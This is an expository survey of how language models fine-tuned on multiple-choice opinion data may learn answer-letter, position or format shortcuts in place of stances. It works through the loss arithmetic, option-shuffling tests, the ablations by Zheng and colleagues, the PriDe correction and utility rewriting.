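# Answer-letter and format shortcuts in language models fine-tuned on multiple-choice opinions

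## How models are trained on survey answers

Opinion fine-tuning further trains a language model on survey or preference questions paired with chosen answers. The questions mostly come from public opinion polls and personality questionnaires. The answers are short, often a single letter for the option a respondent picked or a number on a scale. Researchers use the method to make a model answer surveys as some population would, or to give it values it did not show before. The training directly changes which letters and numbers the model produces, which makes it hard to establish whether the model has also acquired anything worth calling an opinion.

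### From next-token prediction to fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or single characters such as "A" or "5". The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After a list of lettered options and the word "Answer:", a capital letter is a likely next token, so multiple-choice surveys are easy to give to a model.

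Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a desired response. It starts from the existing weights and raises the probability of each response token given the prompt and the response so far, an objective written out in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). The prompt's tokens are often not scored. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) train models on survey answers and score only the answer letter and the marker that ends the answer. Their examples can be up to 256 tokens long, so a prompt with a page of context and a question may teach the model only one letter.

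Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and produces a full-sized copy of the model for each task. Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which eases both problems by freezing the original weights and training a small added set. LoRA replaces a d × k weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original before the first training step. Skobelev and colleagues use LoRA to train between 0.47% and 0.79% of the parameters of four small models.

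The size of the update does not show what the model has learned, so a small update does not have to mean a superficial habit. Hu and colleagues designed the method on the hypothesis that the weight changes needed for a new task are of low rank, in which case a small update might change behaviour a great deal.

### OpinionQA and a worked example

Many of the survey questions in this literature come from OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They built it from the American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 people in the United States whom the Pew Research Center surveys repeatedly. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls conducted between 2017 and 2021, on subjects such as guns, privacy and trust in science, and tabulated the answers for the public as a whole and for 60 demographic groups.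 They edited the questions lightly, mainly so that each would make sense on its own.

They also kept the options in Pew's order. Pew does not shuffle ordered answers, such as those running from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", because it regards the order as information for the respondent. As a result, A is the strongest or most favourable answer in many items.

The name OpinionQA can refer to the full dataset or to a subset of 500 questions on which groups often disagree, which Santurkar and colleagues selected for one of their analyses. In later papers, it tends to mean the subset. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025), for example, describes the dataset as 500 contentious questions from 14 polls and notes that it has become popular for simulating people and for fitting models to the preferences of different groups. Santurkar and colleagues intended a narrower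 use, as a probe of existing models, and warned against treating it as a benchmark to be "indiscriminately optimized".

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, which trains on the larger set, reproduces a typical item. With its wording shortened, and with one respondent's answer as the target, it gives this training example:

```
Question: What priority would you give to increasing federal spending on education?
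A. Top priority
B. Important, but not a top priority
C. Lower priority
D. Should not be done
Answer:

Target: A
```

The prompt is everything up to and including "Answer:", and the target is one token, the letter A. The model is not trained to produce the words "top priority". Only the prompt shows that A stands for that option, so the model has to infer the connection from it.

Prompts often describe the person who is supposed to be answering. Skobelev and colleagues open each prompt with a short profile (in the American surveys, the decade, age, sex, race, region and education) and end it with a request for a single letter. Santurkar and colleagues tried supplying this information in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a free-text biography, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member of a given group.

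### Three kinds of target

The target in the example is a single letter, but experiments differ in whose answer it represents. Skobelev and colleagues use individual respondents' answers, with about 4.7 million training pairs of a respondent and a question drawn from the General Social Survey, which has questioned American adults since 1972. Two people with the same profile may have answered differently, so the same prompt can appear many times with different letters after it. A cruder method keeps only the most common answer in each group. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) describe this method and argue against it in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. An experimenter who wants to instil a particular view can instead use the letter that expresses it as the target.

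The second kind is a number on a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers, such as 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", usually attached to a statement. The education item might become "The federal government should spend more on education", with 5 as the target. The digit names an option and also marks a place on the scale, so the prompt has to specify which way the scale runs. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a second language model to rewrite multiple-choice questions as scale items, starting from a four-point scale on which 4 means the strongest disagreement. A model that tends to answer with high numbers would appear to agree with statements on the first scale and disagree with them on the second.

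Personality questionnaires commonly use such scales, and some experiments train models on them. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) fine-tunes models on essays associated with a personality type. In one condition, it also appends about half of a questionnaire, with answers, so that the model can learn how essays and test answers relate. The answers are either those of an ideal example of the type or a randomised set whose average trait scores match it.

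Some questions in the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, use a ten-point scale. Skobelev and colleagues put a letter in front of each point, from A for 1 to J for 10, so the training target is still a letter.

The third kind of target is the distribution of human answers over the letters. For the education question, Jo gives the human answers as 53.8% A, 34.0% B, 8.2% C and 3.9% D. These shares are the training target, and the loss falls as the model's probabilities for the four letters approach them. Using only the most common answer, A, as the target would discard the answers of the 46% of people who chose something else.

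Suh and colleagues trained models on answer distributions for 22 subpopulations, including Southerners, Democrats and people without a high school diploma, and named the group in the prompt. They judged the 500-question OpinionQA too small for training and kept it for testing. They trained on 3,229 other questions, which they compiled from later American Trends Panel polls.

These differences affect what we can say a model has learned. One-letter targets train a model to give a single answer, while distributions train it to match a spread of answers. A model that matched the education figures perfectly would choose "top priority" only slightly more than half the time.

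### Why train a model on a survey

The most common motive in this work is to simulate survey respondents. Surveys are slow and expensive, and Suh and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts answers well could help researchers pilot a questionnaire, decide which groups to over-sample and test their analysis before fieldwork. They present it as an aid to survey design and do not propose replacing respondents. Jo imagines a voter who wants to know how Californians are likely to vote on a ballot measure that nobody has polled.

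Other researchers aim to change the model's own personality or values, and training on survey answers is one way to do this. *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries* (2025) instead edits a model's completions of either/or questions about itself, such as whether it follows its heart or its head. The edit targets a word like "heart", which has a meaning outside the question, unlike the answer letter A.

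A third motive is to fit a model to the preferences of a particular group or culture, or to the range of views in a society. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work that fine-tuned models on the World Values Survey to match a culture or a country's population. Jo classes his experiments as pluralistic alignment, the idea that training should preserve differences in people's values instead of aiming at one correct answer.

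How much a letter habit matters depends on the purpose of the training. If the goal is only to predict answers to new questions in a fixed format, a strong letter habit is tolerable as long as the predictions are accurate. It could defeat the purpose of training a model to have different values, because people will mostly talk to that model in ordinary prose, without answer options.

### Stance or shortcut

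Researchers usually measure a model's opinions at the same token that the training adjusts. Santurkar and colleagues take the probability of each answer letter after "Answer:", ignore all other continuations, and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to one, treating refusals separately. Skobelev and colleagues measure their fine-tuned models similarly. For scale items, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) does the equivalent with the tokens "1" to "5", without training the models. The method is exact and takes little compute, but it can show a clear preference for A even when the model's most probable reply is a refusal or a paragraph of qualifications. In a model fine-tuned on opinions, it also tests only the token that was trained, where success is least surprising.

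If a model gives the desired letters after training, its answers could reflect a stance, meaning a position on the content of a question that stays the same when the wording, labels or answer format change. A model with a stance in favour of education spending would pick "top priority" if that option moved from A to D, would agree with a statement to the same effect, and would argue for the spending if asked about it without answer options. If the training target was a distribution, the share of each opinion should stay the same under such changes. This definition concerns behaviour and leaves open whether a model believes anything. Santurkar and colleagues likewise speak of language models' opinions for brevity, and do not regard the models as having opinions of their own.

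A model could also produce the desired letters through a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers on the training data by using a feature other than the intended one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a program that recognises cows in photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier can label nearly all its training photographs correctly by detecting grass. It will do equally well on similar new photographs, but it will fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

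Machine learning researchers ordinarily test a model on data held back from training. This doesn't expose the shortcut in the cow example, because the held-back cows are standing on grass too. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that only test data that differ systematically from the training data can expose a shortcut. In survey data, a shortcut can be anything that goes along with the desired answers but isn't part of their content, such as a letter, a place in the list or the high end of a scale. Testing on new questions with the same layout and option order therefore can't expose a model's reliance on such shortcuts.

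A model may well learn both behaviours, following the content of one question and defaulting to a particular answer letter on the next. The evidence also comes from different kinds of model. Some experiments use models fine-tuned on opinions, some use models fine-tuned on factual multiple-choice questions, and some use models with neither kind of fine-tuning. Finding a letter bias in one kind does not show that the others have it.

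## What a one-letter target can teach

When the training target is a single letter, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to that letter. Very different ways of choosing letters can achieve a low loss, including some that have nothing to do with opinions.

### The loss on one answer token

Fine-tuning lowers the cross-entropy loss. For a one-letter target, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the letter:

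```
loss = −ln P(target letter | prompt)
```

The training program averages this over all examples. If the target for the education question is A and the model gives A a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.8 the loss is 0.22, and at 1 it is zero. When the target is a distribution, the loss is −Σ pₖ ln P(k), where pₖ is the share of people who chose option k. A one-letter target is the case where one share is 1 and the rest are 0.

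The probability in this formula is a share of the whole vocabulary, so the loss has two parts:

```
loss = −ln P(any answer letter) − ln P(target letter | some answer letter)
```

Before fine-tuning, a model might put only 60% of its probability on the four letters and divide it evenly, which gives each letter 0.15 and a loss of 1.90. Moving the other 40% evenly onto the letters would lower the loss by 0.51 nats without favouring any answer. A steep early fall in the loss may therefore mean only that the model has learned to reply with a bare letter. The calculations below exclude this effect by assuming that the letters' probabilities add up to one.

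### Five rules that fit the same letters

Suppose a researcher wants a model to favour public spending and trains it on 500 four-option items. The target for each item is the letter of the most pro-spending option. The model could lower its loss by learning any of at least five rules.

The simplest shortcut is a label preference, where the model produces A more often because A is often the target. With a position preference, the model favors a place in the list, such as the top, whatever letter appears there.

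The model could also memorise the letter for each item by linking some feature of the item's wording to, for example, the letter C, without using the content of option C. Even a small LoRA update has ample capacity for this, since the answers to 500 four-option items amount to at most 1,000 bits.

A model with a format-bound stance reads the question and the options and picks the option that favours spending, but only when the prompt looks like a survey. If someone asked it in ordinary prose whether schools need more money, it would reply as it did before training. A model with a general stance would favour spending in both settings.

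Label and position preferences can't bring the loss close to zero unless nearly all the targets share a letter. Memorised letters, a format-bound stance and a general stance all can, because each can produce the right letter for every training item. Correct answers on held-back survey items count against memorisation, since the model has no stored letters for them, but they don't distinguish a format-bound stance from a general one. The loss is computed only on survey prompts, so what the model would write in reply to other prompts doesn't affect it.

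Even without opinion fine-tuning, GPT-4o behaves like a mixture of these rules in an example from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). When offered $3,000 or a car, it answered A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000.

### A rule that ignores the question

How much a letter habit can gain depends on how often each letter is the right answer. Take a survey that always prints its four-option scale in the same order, with training answers that are 55% A, 25% B, 15% C and 5% D. A model that ignores the question does best by giving the letters exactly these probabilities on every prompt. Its average loss is:

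```
0.55 × 0.598 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.15 × 1.897 + 0.05 × 2.996 = 1.11 nats
```

Guessing evenly among the four letters gives a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The habit therefore removes a fifth of the loss without using any of the question. If we score the model by its most probable letter, it answers A every time and is right 55% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Training with cross-entropy teaches a model the letters' frequencies and doesn't reward a stronger preference than those frequencies justify. A model that gave A a probability of 0.97 on every prompt, and 0.01 to each of the others, would have a loss of 2.09 nats, well above the loss from giving all four letters equal probability. The preference looks more extreme when an experimenter records only the top letter.

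If each letter is the target in 25% of the examples, the best fixed probabilities are 25% each. The loss is then 1.39 nats, so a rule that ignores the question gains nothing over even guessing. In general, such a rule can lower the loss, compared with even guessing, by at most ln K minus the entropy of the letter frequencies, where K is the number of options. That difference is zero only when the letters are equally frequent.

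The habit is also easy to pick up early in training. The slope of the loss with respect to a letter's score is the model's probability for that letter minus its target share. Starting from even probabilities, the average example pushes A's score up with a strength of 0.30, leaves B's unchanged, and pushes C's and D's down with strengths of 0.10 and 0.20. Items about guns, schools and privacy all contribute to this push, while the updates specific to each item's content differ and partly cancel out in the average. With balanced letters, the average push on every letter is zero.

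The model may still learn more than the letter habit. In the pro-spending example, it could gain the remaining 1.11 nats by following the content. But the habit is useful even to a model that reads the questions, because where the content leaves the answer unclear, the best prediction of the training letter leans towards the common letters. New questions are often unclear in this sense, so we might expect a letter habit to show most on them.

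A model has much less left to gain when the targets are distributions, or the answers of individuals who disagree with each other. Even a model that matched the human answers to Jo's education question exactly would have a loss of 1.03 nats on it, because people's answers vary that much. The question-blind rule, which always predicts 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, gets 1.07. It comes within 0.04 nats of the best possible score because this item's distribution is close to the average, and it would fall further short on items with unusual distributions. A low average loss on survey distributions therefore needs to be compared with the loss of the best question-blind rule, because uniform guessing is too weak a baseline.

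### Why a fixed order hides the difference

In the example, a preference for A is also a preference for the top of the list. If the scale always runs from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", it is a preference for strong agreement as well. Label, position and meaning coincide in every training prompt:

| Label | Position | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | First | Strongly agree |
| B | Second | Agree |
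| C | Third | Disagree |
| D | Fourth | Strongly disagree |

Any rule stated in terms of one column can be restated exactly in terms of the others. "Give 55% to A", "give 55% to the top option" and "give 55% to strong agreement" produce the same probabilities on every training prompt, and therefore the same loss. The same is true of rules that depend on the question, such as "pick A for items about schools" and "pick strong agreement for items about schools". Ten times as many questions in the same layout wouldn't distinguish these rules, because the columns would agree in every new row too.

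Reversing the scale separates meaning from the other two columns, since "strongly disagree" then comes first and has the letter A. Label and position still go together as long as the letters run from A to D down the page. To separate them, an experimenter has to print the letters out of order or replace them with other symbols. Even a real preference for the meaning "strongly agree" may not be a stance on public spending, because a model could agree with every statement it is given.

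Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several different solutions fit the training data and the loss equally well. The cow photographs that Geirhos and colleagues describe are an example, since nothing in them shows whether the label refers to the animal or the grass. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for deliberately training several models that perform similarly on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The number of such models that can be found indicates how far the task is from having a unique solution.

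Something other than the data must then determine which rule the model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) includes a case study of language models trained on general text and then fine-tuned. It found that underspecification contributes to shortcut learning at both stages, and concluded that the architecture does not force a model to learn shortcuts. The experiments did not involve survey letters, but they suggest that two models fine-tuned on the same opinion survey could learn different rules, perhaps because one was already more likely to answer A. They also suggest that the remedy is to add information, and varying the order of the options is an easy way to do so.

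### Utility rewriting

Mazeika and colleagues provide a test case, since their stated aim was to change a model's values. Their "utility control" method is meant to reshape the preferences behind a model's behaviour, unlike methods that modify surface behaviour. The training is supervised fine-tuning on the letters A and B.

Their questions offer two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and ask which the model would prefer. To summarise many such choices, they give each outcome x a utility, a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The fitted probability of preferring x to y is

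```
P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )
```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Outcomes with higher means usually win. A model whose choices fit this formula well has a consistent ranking of outcomes, and utility rewriting tries to replace that ranking with another one.

The new ranking came from a simulated citizen assembly. For each question, Mazeika and colleagues drew six profiles from United States census data, with details such as age, occupation and income, and added a party affiliation at random. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large open-weight model, then voted as each citizen. If four of the six preferred option A, the target was 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. In the paper's notation, with p as the share for A, the loss on a question is

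```
−p ln P(A | question) − (1 − p) ln P(B | question)
```

This is the loss for a distribution over two letters. When the vote is unanimous, the target is a single letter. No human citizens voted, so the NeurIPS version of the paper describes the experiment as a proof of concept.

A second term, which Mazeika and colleagues call a language-modelling loss, protects the model's general abilities. To compute it, they ran the trained and original models on the same general instruction-following texts and added up the squared differences between their hidden states, the internal activations at each layer. Despite its name, the term doesn't score next-token predictions. They also froze the output layer, which converts the last hidden state into token scores. The model can still learn a letter habit by shifting its hidden state at the end of every A/B question in a direction that the frozen layer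 turns into a higher score for A.

The protective term can also affect which rule is easiest to learn. It does not penalise a letter habit or a stance that appears only on A/B questions. A general stance might require changes in how the model processes ordinary requests, and the term penalises those changes. The penalty could be small, since general instructions seldom touch on the trained preferences, but any effect it has would favour keeping the change within the survey format.

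*LLM-as-Jev* (2026), which fine-tunes language models to choose among candidate options, aims for this kind of confinement. Its updates should change only the relative preferences among the options and leave all other predictions intact, so its loss adds penalties for drifting from the original model, including one on next-token predictions at positions in the surrounding context. This is sensible for a decision-making component, but a researcher who wants to change a model's values in conversation would be training towards the wrong rule.

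### What the held-out result rules out

Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the preferences of the assembly's majority. They sampled 12,746 questions from the possible pairs of 373 outcomes, trained the model for two passes on 10,196 of them and held back the other 2,550. On the held-back questions, the model agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time before training and 90.6% afterwards.

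The rewritten model must have been using the content of the options to reach 90.6%. A pure label preference is a poor explanation, because it would reach that score only if the majority's choice had the same letter in about nine out of ten test questions. Memorised letters don't explain the score either, so long as the test pairs are new to the model.

However, the model could do so without learning a general stance. Mazeika and colleagues split the data by question and do not mention holding back any outcomes. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so to answer a new question, the model only had to combine what it had learned about two familiar outcomes. A table of 373 scores, one per outcome, would be enough if the assembly's votes were consistent. Such a table does rank the outcomes by content, but learning it wouldn't necessarily let the model rank a new outcome.

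Part of the gain may also have come from correcting a bias toward the letter A. If the original model answered A whenever it had no clear preference, it would have got about half of those questions wrong, and training could have corrected this without changing any of its firm preferences. Comparing accuracy by letter before and after training would show how much this contributed.

Two further results from Mazeika and colleagues bear on how far the change spread. They measured the model's utilities over 150 policy proposals and found less political bias after the rewriting. They used the same forced-choice questions, so this tests how widely the change spread across subjects but not whether it spread to other formats. They also posed open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and counted how often the model named the option its A/B choices ranked highest. The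 share fell from 36.6% before the rewriting to 30.0% after it. They take this as a sign that the model still uses its utilities, but its free-text answers differed from its A/B choices in most cases both before and after. Because the measure only compares these two kinds of answer with each other, it doesn't show whether the free-text answers moved towards the assembly's preferences.

### Training on both orders

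Mazeika and colleagues measured preferences by asking each question ten times with the options in each order and pooling the answers. They do not report whether the training questions also appeared in both orders, or whether the simulated citizens saw both. If each citizen saw only one order, any letter preference in the 70-billion-parameter model playing the citizens would have passed into the training targets.

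To see what both orders would have achieved, take a pair in which a share p of the assembly prefers the parrot. With the parrot as option A, the target for A is p. After a swap it is 1 − p. Now suppose that the model follows a pure label rule and gives A the same probability q every time. Its average loss over the two versions is

```
½[−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)] + ½[−(1 − p) ln q − p ln(1 − q)]
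= −½[ln q + ln(1 − q)]
```

The share p has dropped out, so the result is the same for every pair, however lopsided the vote. The loss is lowest with even guessing (q = ½), where it equals ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that always put 90% on A would have a loss of 1.20 nats. Training on both orders therefore removes the reward for a label preference and penalizes any preference the model already had.

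Printing each pair once, in a random order, would come close to this. A would be the majority's choice about half the time across the dataset, so a general leaning towards A would barely help the model. But the majority's choice in each pair would keep the same letter throughout training, so the model could still memorise it. With both orders in the data, remembering that the parrot question goes with A is useless, because half the time it goes with B. The model would have to remember the order too, which is close to reading the options. A fixed but arbitrary order is riskier. If the outcomes came from a list that happened to put the pleasant ones first, and the earlier outcome always became option A, the letter would predict the answer.

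Swapping the two outcomes makes a preference for either a letter or a position useless, which is enough for training, though it doesn't separate label from position because option A still comes first. A four-option item needs at least four versions, for example the four rotations of the list, so that every option appears once under each letter. The model can still learn a stance tied to the survey format, because all the versions are survey questions.

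### What each rule predicts

Several rules can fit the training answers, so telling them apart requires prompts on which they give different answers. The table lists what a model would do if it followed only one rule, using the statement "The federal government should spend more on education", with four options from "A. Strongly agree" to "D. Strongly disagree" and A as the trained answer. Shuffling moves the option texts but keeps the letters in order from A to D down the page. Here, it moves "strongly agree" away from the top.

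Replacing the labels without moving the options doesn't distinguish a position preference from a stance, and paraphrasing the question can expose only memorised letters. How a memorising model reacts to new wording depends on how closely the new prompt has to resemble the old one, so the table can't include a definite prediction for it. The predictions for the two stances also assume good symbol binding, the ability to connect each label with the text of its option. A model that favours education spending but loses track of which letter goes with which option would fail the shuffling test for a reason unrelated to its opinions.

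| Change to the prompt | Label preference | Position preference | Memorised letter | Format-bound stance | General stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options shuffled | A, whatever it now means | First option, whatever it now means | A, if the question's wording is the cue | "Strongly agree", under its new letter | "Strongly agree", under its new letter |
| Labels replaced (A–D become P–S) | No trained preference | First option, P | No trained answer | P, "strongly agree" | P, "strongly agree" |
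| Scale reversed | A, now "strongly disagree" | First option, now "strongly disagree" | A, now "strongly disagree" | D, now "strongly agree" | D, now "strongly agree" |
| Statement negated ("should not spend more") | A, "strongly agree" | First option, "strongly agree" | A if the wording is close enough | D, "strongly disagree" | D, "strongly disagree" |
| Question paraphrased | A | First option | A if the wording is close enough | A, for its content | A, for its content |
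| New question about public spending | A, whatever it means | First option, whatever it means | No trained answer | The pro-spending option | The pro-spending option |
| Options removed, answer in prose | No trained view | No trained view | No trained view | The view held before training | Support for spending |

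## Letter and position preferences, and the test of shuffling the options

Shuffling the options is the easiest of these tests to run. An experimenter asks the same question several times with the options in different orders and checks whether the model keeps choosing the same option text. The cause of a failure is harder to identify, because an ordinary shuffle changes both an option's letter and its place in the list.

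### Measuring a preference

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model chooses different content when only the order or labels of the options change. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) computes it over cyclic rotations, in which every option moves up one place and the top one goes to the bottom. A four-option question needs four prompts, and it counts as flipped unless the model picks the same text in all four. Other papers compare the original order with a single shuffle, which gives the model fewer chances to change its answer, so the two kinds of flip rate aren't directly comparable.

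A flip rate also needs a baseline, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes answer an identical prompt differently. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, found that Grok 4's scores on one small test varied a lot with the order of the options. Further runs with the order fixed suggested that reordering had a larger effect than random sampling.

The flip rate doesn't show which letter benefits. For questions with right answers, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measures this using each letter's recall, which is the model's accuracy on the questions where that letter is the right answer. A model with no preference should have about the same recall for every letter, so the paper takes the standard deviation of the recalls, called RStd. A model that picks letters at random would have a high flip rate and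 a low RStd. When *A, B, C, or Stable?* had Qwen2.5-7B reason before answering a set of science questions, its accuracy rose and its RStd got worse, but its flip rate did not clearly change.

Opinion questions have no right answer, so an experimenter cannot calculate recall, but can average the probability of each letter over all rotations of the options. Each option appears once under each letter, so a model that follows only the content gives each of k letters an average probability of 1/k. For a model trained on answer distributions, comparing the full distributions is also better than comparing the top answers. If a model gives two options 34% and 33%, a small change in these probabilities can flip its top answer.

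### Separating the letter from the place

In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) moved the right answer to each letter in turn and found that some models avoid D. Because D was always the last option, these models may be avoiding either the letter or the last position.

To separate the two, the letters have to move as well. A question about education spending with two options has four versions:

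| Options as printed | Model that prefers A | Model that prefers the first option | Model that supports the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Support, B. Oppose | Support | Support | Support |
| A. Oppose, B. Support | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| B. Support, A. Oppose | Oppose | Support | Support |
| B. Oppose, A. Support | Support | Oppose | Support |

An ordinary shuffle uses only the top two rows, where the first two models give identical answers. Averaged over all four versions, the probability of "A" measures the label preference and the probability of the first option measures the position preference.

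An experimenter can also replace the letters with other symbols or remove them. All three methods have side effects. Putting the letters out of order makes the prompt unusual, the model may prefer some of the new symbols to others, and without labels it has to answer in a different way.

### The ablations by Zheng and colleagues

Zheng and colleagues made the first broad attempt at this separation, on 20 models that included the early Llama, Vicuna and Falcon families and GPT-3.5-turbo. They used factual and common-sense questions, and none of the models had been fine-tuned on opinions. Moving every right answer in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, to A raised Llama-30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5-turbo did best when the right answer was C and worst when it was D. Letter preferences showed no consistent pattern even among models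 of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data.

They then ran two ablations, experiments that each remove one possible cause. In the first, they shuffled the letters so that B, for example, could appear anywhere in the list. If the apparent preference for letters had really been a preference for positions, it should have disappeared. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, RStd barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.1. In the second, they removed the letters and had the model choose among the option texts, and GPT-3.5-turbo's RStd fell to 1.0. Averaged over the 20 models, removing the letters lowered RStd by 5.1 to 6.4 points across the three benchmarks.

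Zheng and colleagues concluded that label preference, which they call token bias, is the larger cause, and that position preference exists but varies irregularly between models and tasks. There were exceptions, such as Llama-2-13B, whose RStd on MMLU rose from 7.5 to 9.6 when the letters were removed. The researchers suggest that the two preferences may have been partly cancelling each other out.

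Some of the fall in RStd in the removal ablation may come from the change in how answers were obtained. Without letters, the open models' answers came from comparing the length-adjusted likelihoods of the option texts, and GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole option. Shuffling the letters avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion, though it made the task harder, lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%.

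Simpler remedies had little effect. Zheng and colleagues tried lower-case letters, digits, a warning that the options were in random order, and step-by-step reasoning. RStd for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU stayed between 3.8 and 6.8 with each of them.

### The PriDe correction

Averaging a model's answers over all rotations cancels letter and position preferences, but it multiplies the cost by the number of options. Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of a leaning towards the letter and a judgment of the text beside it:

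```
P_observed(letter i) = (1/Z) × P_prior(letter i) × P_content(text beside letter i)
```

Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. PriDe first takes a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and puts each of them to the model in all n rotations. For each sampled question q, it averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations and turns the results back into probabilities:

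```
P_prior(letter i | q) = softmax( (1/n) Σ over rotations of log P_observed(letter i | q) )
```

This isolates the prior because a full set of rotations pairs each letter with each option text exactly once. The content terms then have the same sum for every letter, and the softmax cancels anything that all the letters share. PriDe averages the priors from the sampled questions into one general prior. For each remaining question, it runs the model only once, divides each letter's probability by that letter's prior, and rescales the results to sum to one.

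Suppose a model gives "A. Support" 0.9 and "B. Oppose" 0.1, and after a swap gives "A. Oppose" and "B. Support" 0.5 each. The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 for A and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22 for B, which rescale to a prior of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Dividing the original answers by this prior gives 1.2 and 0.4, or 75% support after rescaling. The swapped version gives the same figure. Averaging the two orders would give 70%.

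On the ARC science questions, rotating the options in every question lowered RStd by 8.6 points on average but took four times the normal computation. PriDe with a 5% sample lowered it by 5.6 points with 1.15 times the normal computation. PriDe can also increase the bias when there is little to correct, as it did for Llama-2-70B, whose RStd on these questions rose from 2.3 to 5.2. The answers PriDe changed were mostly ones the model had given with low confidence, which fits the expectation that a letter preference matters most when the content leaves the answer unclear.

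The prior includes the position preference too, since A is always at the top in these rotations, so PriDe corrects for both preferences without separating them. The general prior also assumes a similar leaning on every question, which is a bigger limitation for opinion-tuned models. A model that has memorised A for an item about schools and C for one about guns has a different leaning on each. Averaging over many such items could produce an almost even prior, and PriDe would then correct almost nothing. Detecting the memorised letter would require rotating the options of the individual question.

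PriDe also needs probabilities, which many commercial models don't return. Zheng and colleagues approximated them for GPT-3.5-turbo by sampling 100 answers to each prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that permuting the options is the only workable remedy for models that return only text.

### What newer models show

The finding that label preference is the larger cause does not hold for all newer models. *Prism-1* (2026) varied the options' letters and positions separately on two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. When the options swapped letters but stayed in place, Qwen changed 14.0% of its answers and Gemma 9.1%. When the options moved but kept their letters, Qwen changed 22.7% and Gemma 12.0%, at least as many as under a full shuffle.

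*Prism-1* then fine-tuned both models on about 9,100 decisions, with the options in a new random order for each example. This reduced the changes due to letters alone to 3.8% for Qwen and 5.4% for Gemma. Position still influenced the models, and *Prism-1* attributes most of the remaining order dependence to it.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with legal exam questions. It showed models the options without the question and put the right answer in each of the four places in turn. The models kept favouring the last place when the labels changed, which suggests that the letter was not the main cause, although the labels affected how strong the preference was. The paper describes the bias as "positional first and token-dependent second". The experiment shows which place the models favour when unsure, but it may exaggerate how much this matters in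 normal use, because hiding the question left them little else to go on.

*GYROval* agrees with Zheng and colleagues that labels are important, but describes the direction of the bias as disputed. The models, questions and label symbols all differ between these studies, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Finding out which preference an opinion-tuned model has requires testing that model.

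Studies agree more consistently that order matters less to stronger models, at least on questions with right answers. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options on law school admission test questions changed 0.5–6.2% of answers from frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and 25–30% of answers from small models. The small models gained about as many right answers as they lost, which the paper attributes to randomness. That balance is weak evidence of randomness on its own, because a model that always answered A would also gain and lose about equally if the right answers were evenly spread over the letters.

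A letter preference has little effect when a model can identify the correct answer. Many opinion questions have no clear answer, so low flip rates on exams may not carry over to surveys. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) gives some support for this. It tested five models fine-tuned to choose among options and found that shuffling changed 31.4–54.9% of their answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two of the five had been trained on a set of banking queries that included the test task, and shuffling still changed 11.7% and 7.0% of their answers on that task.

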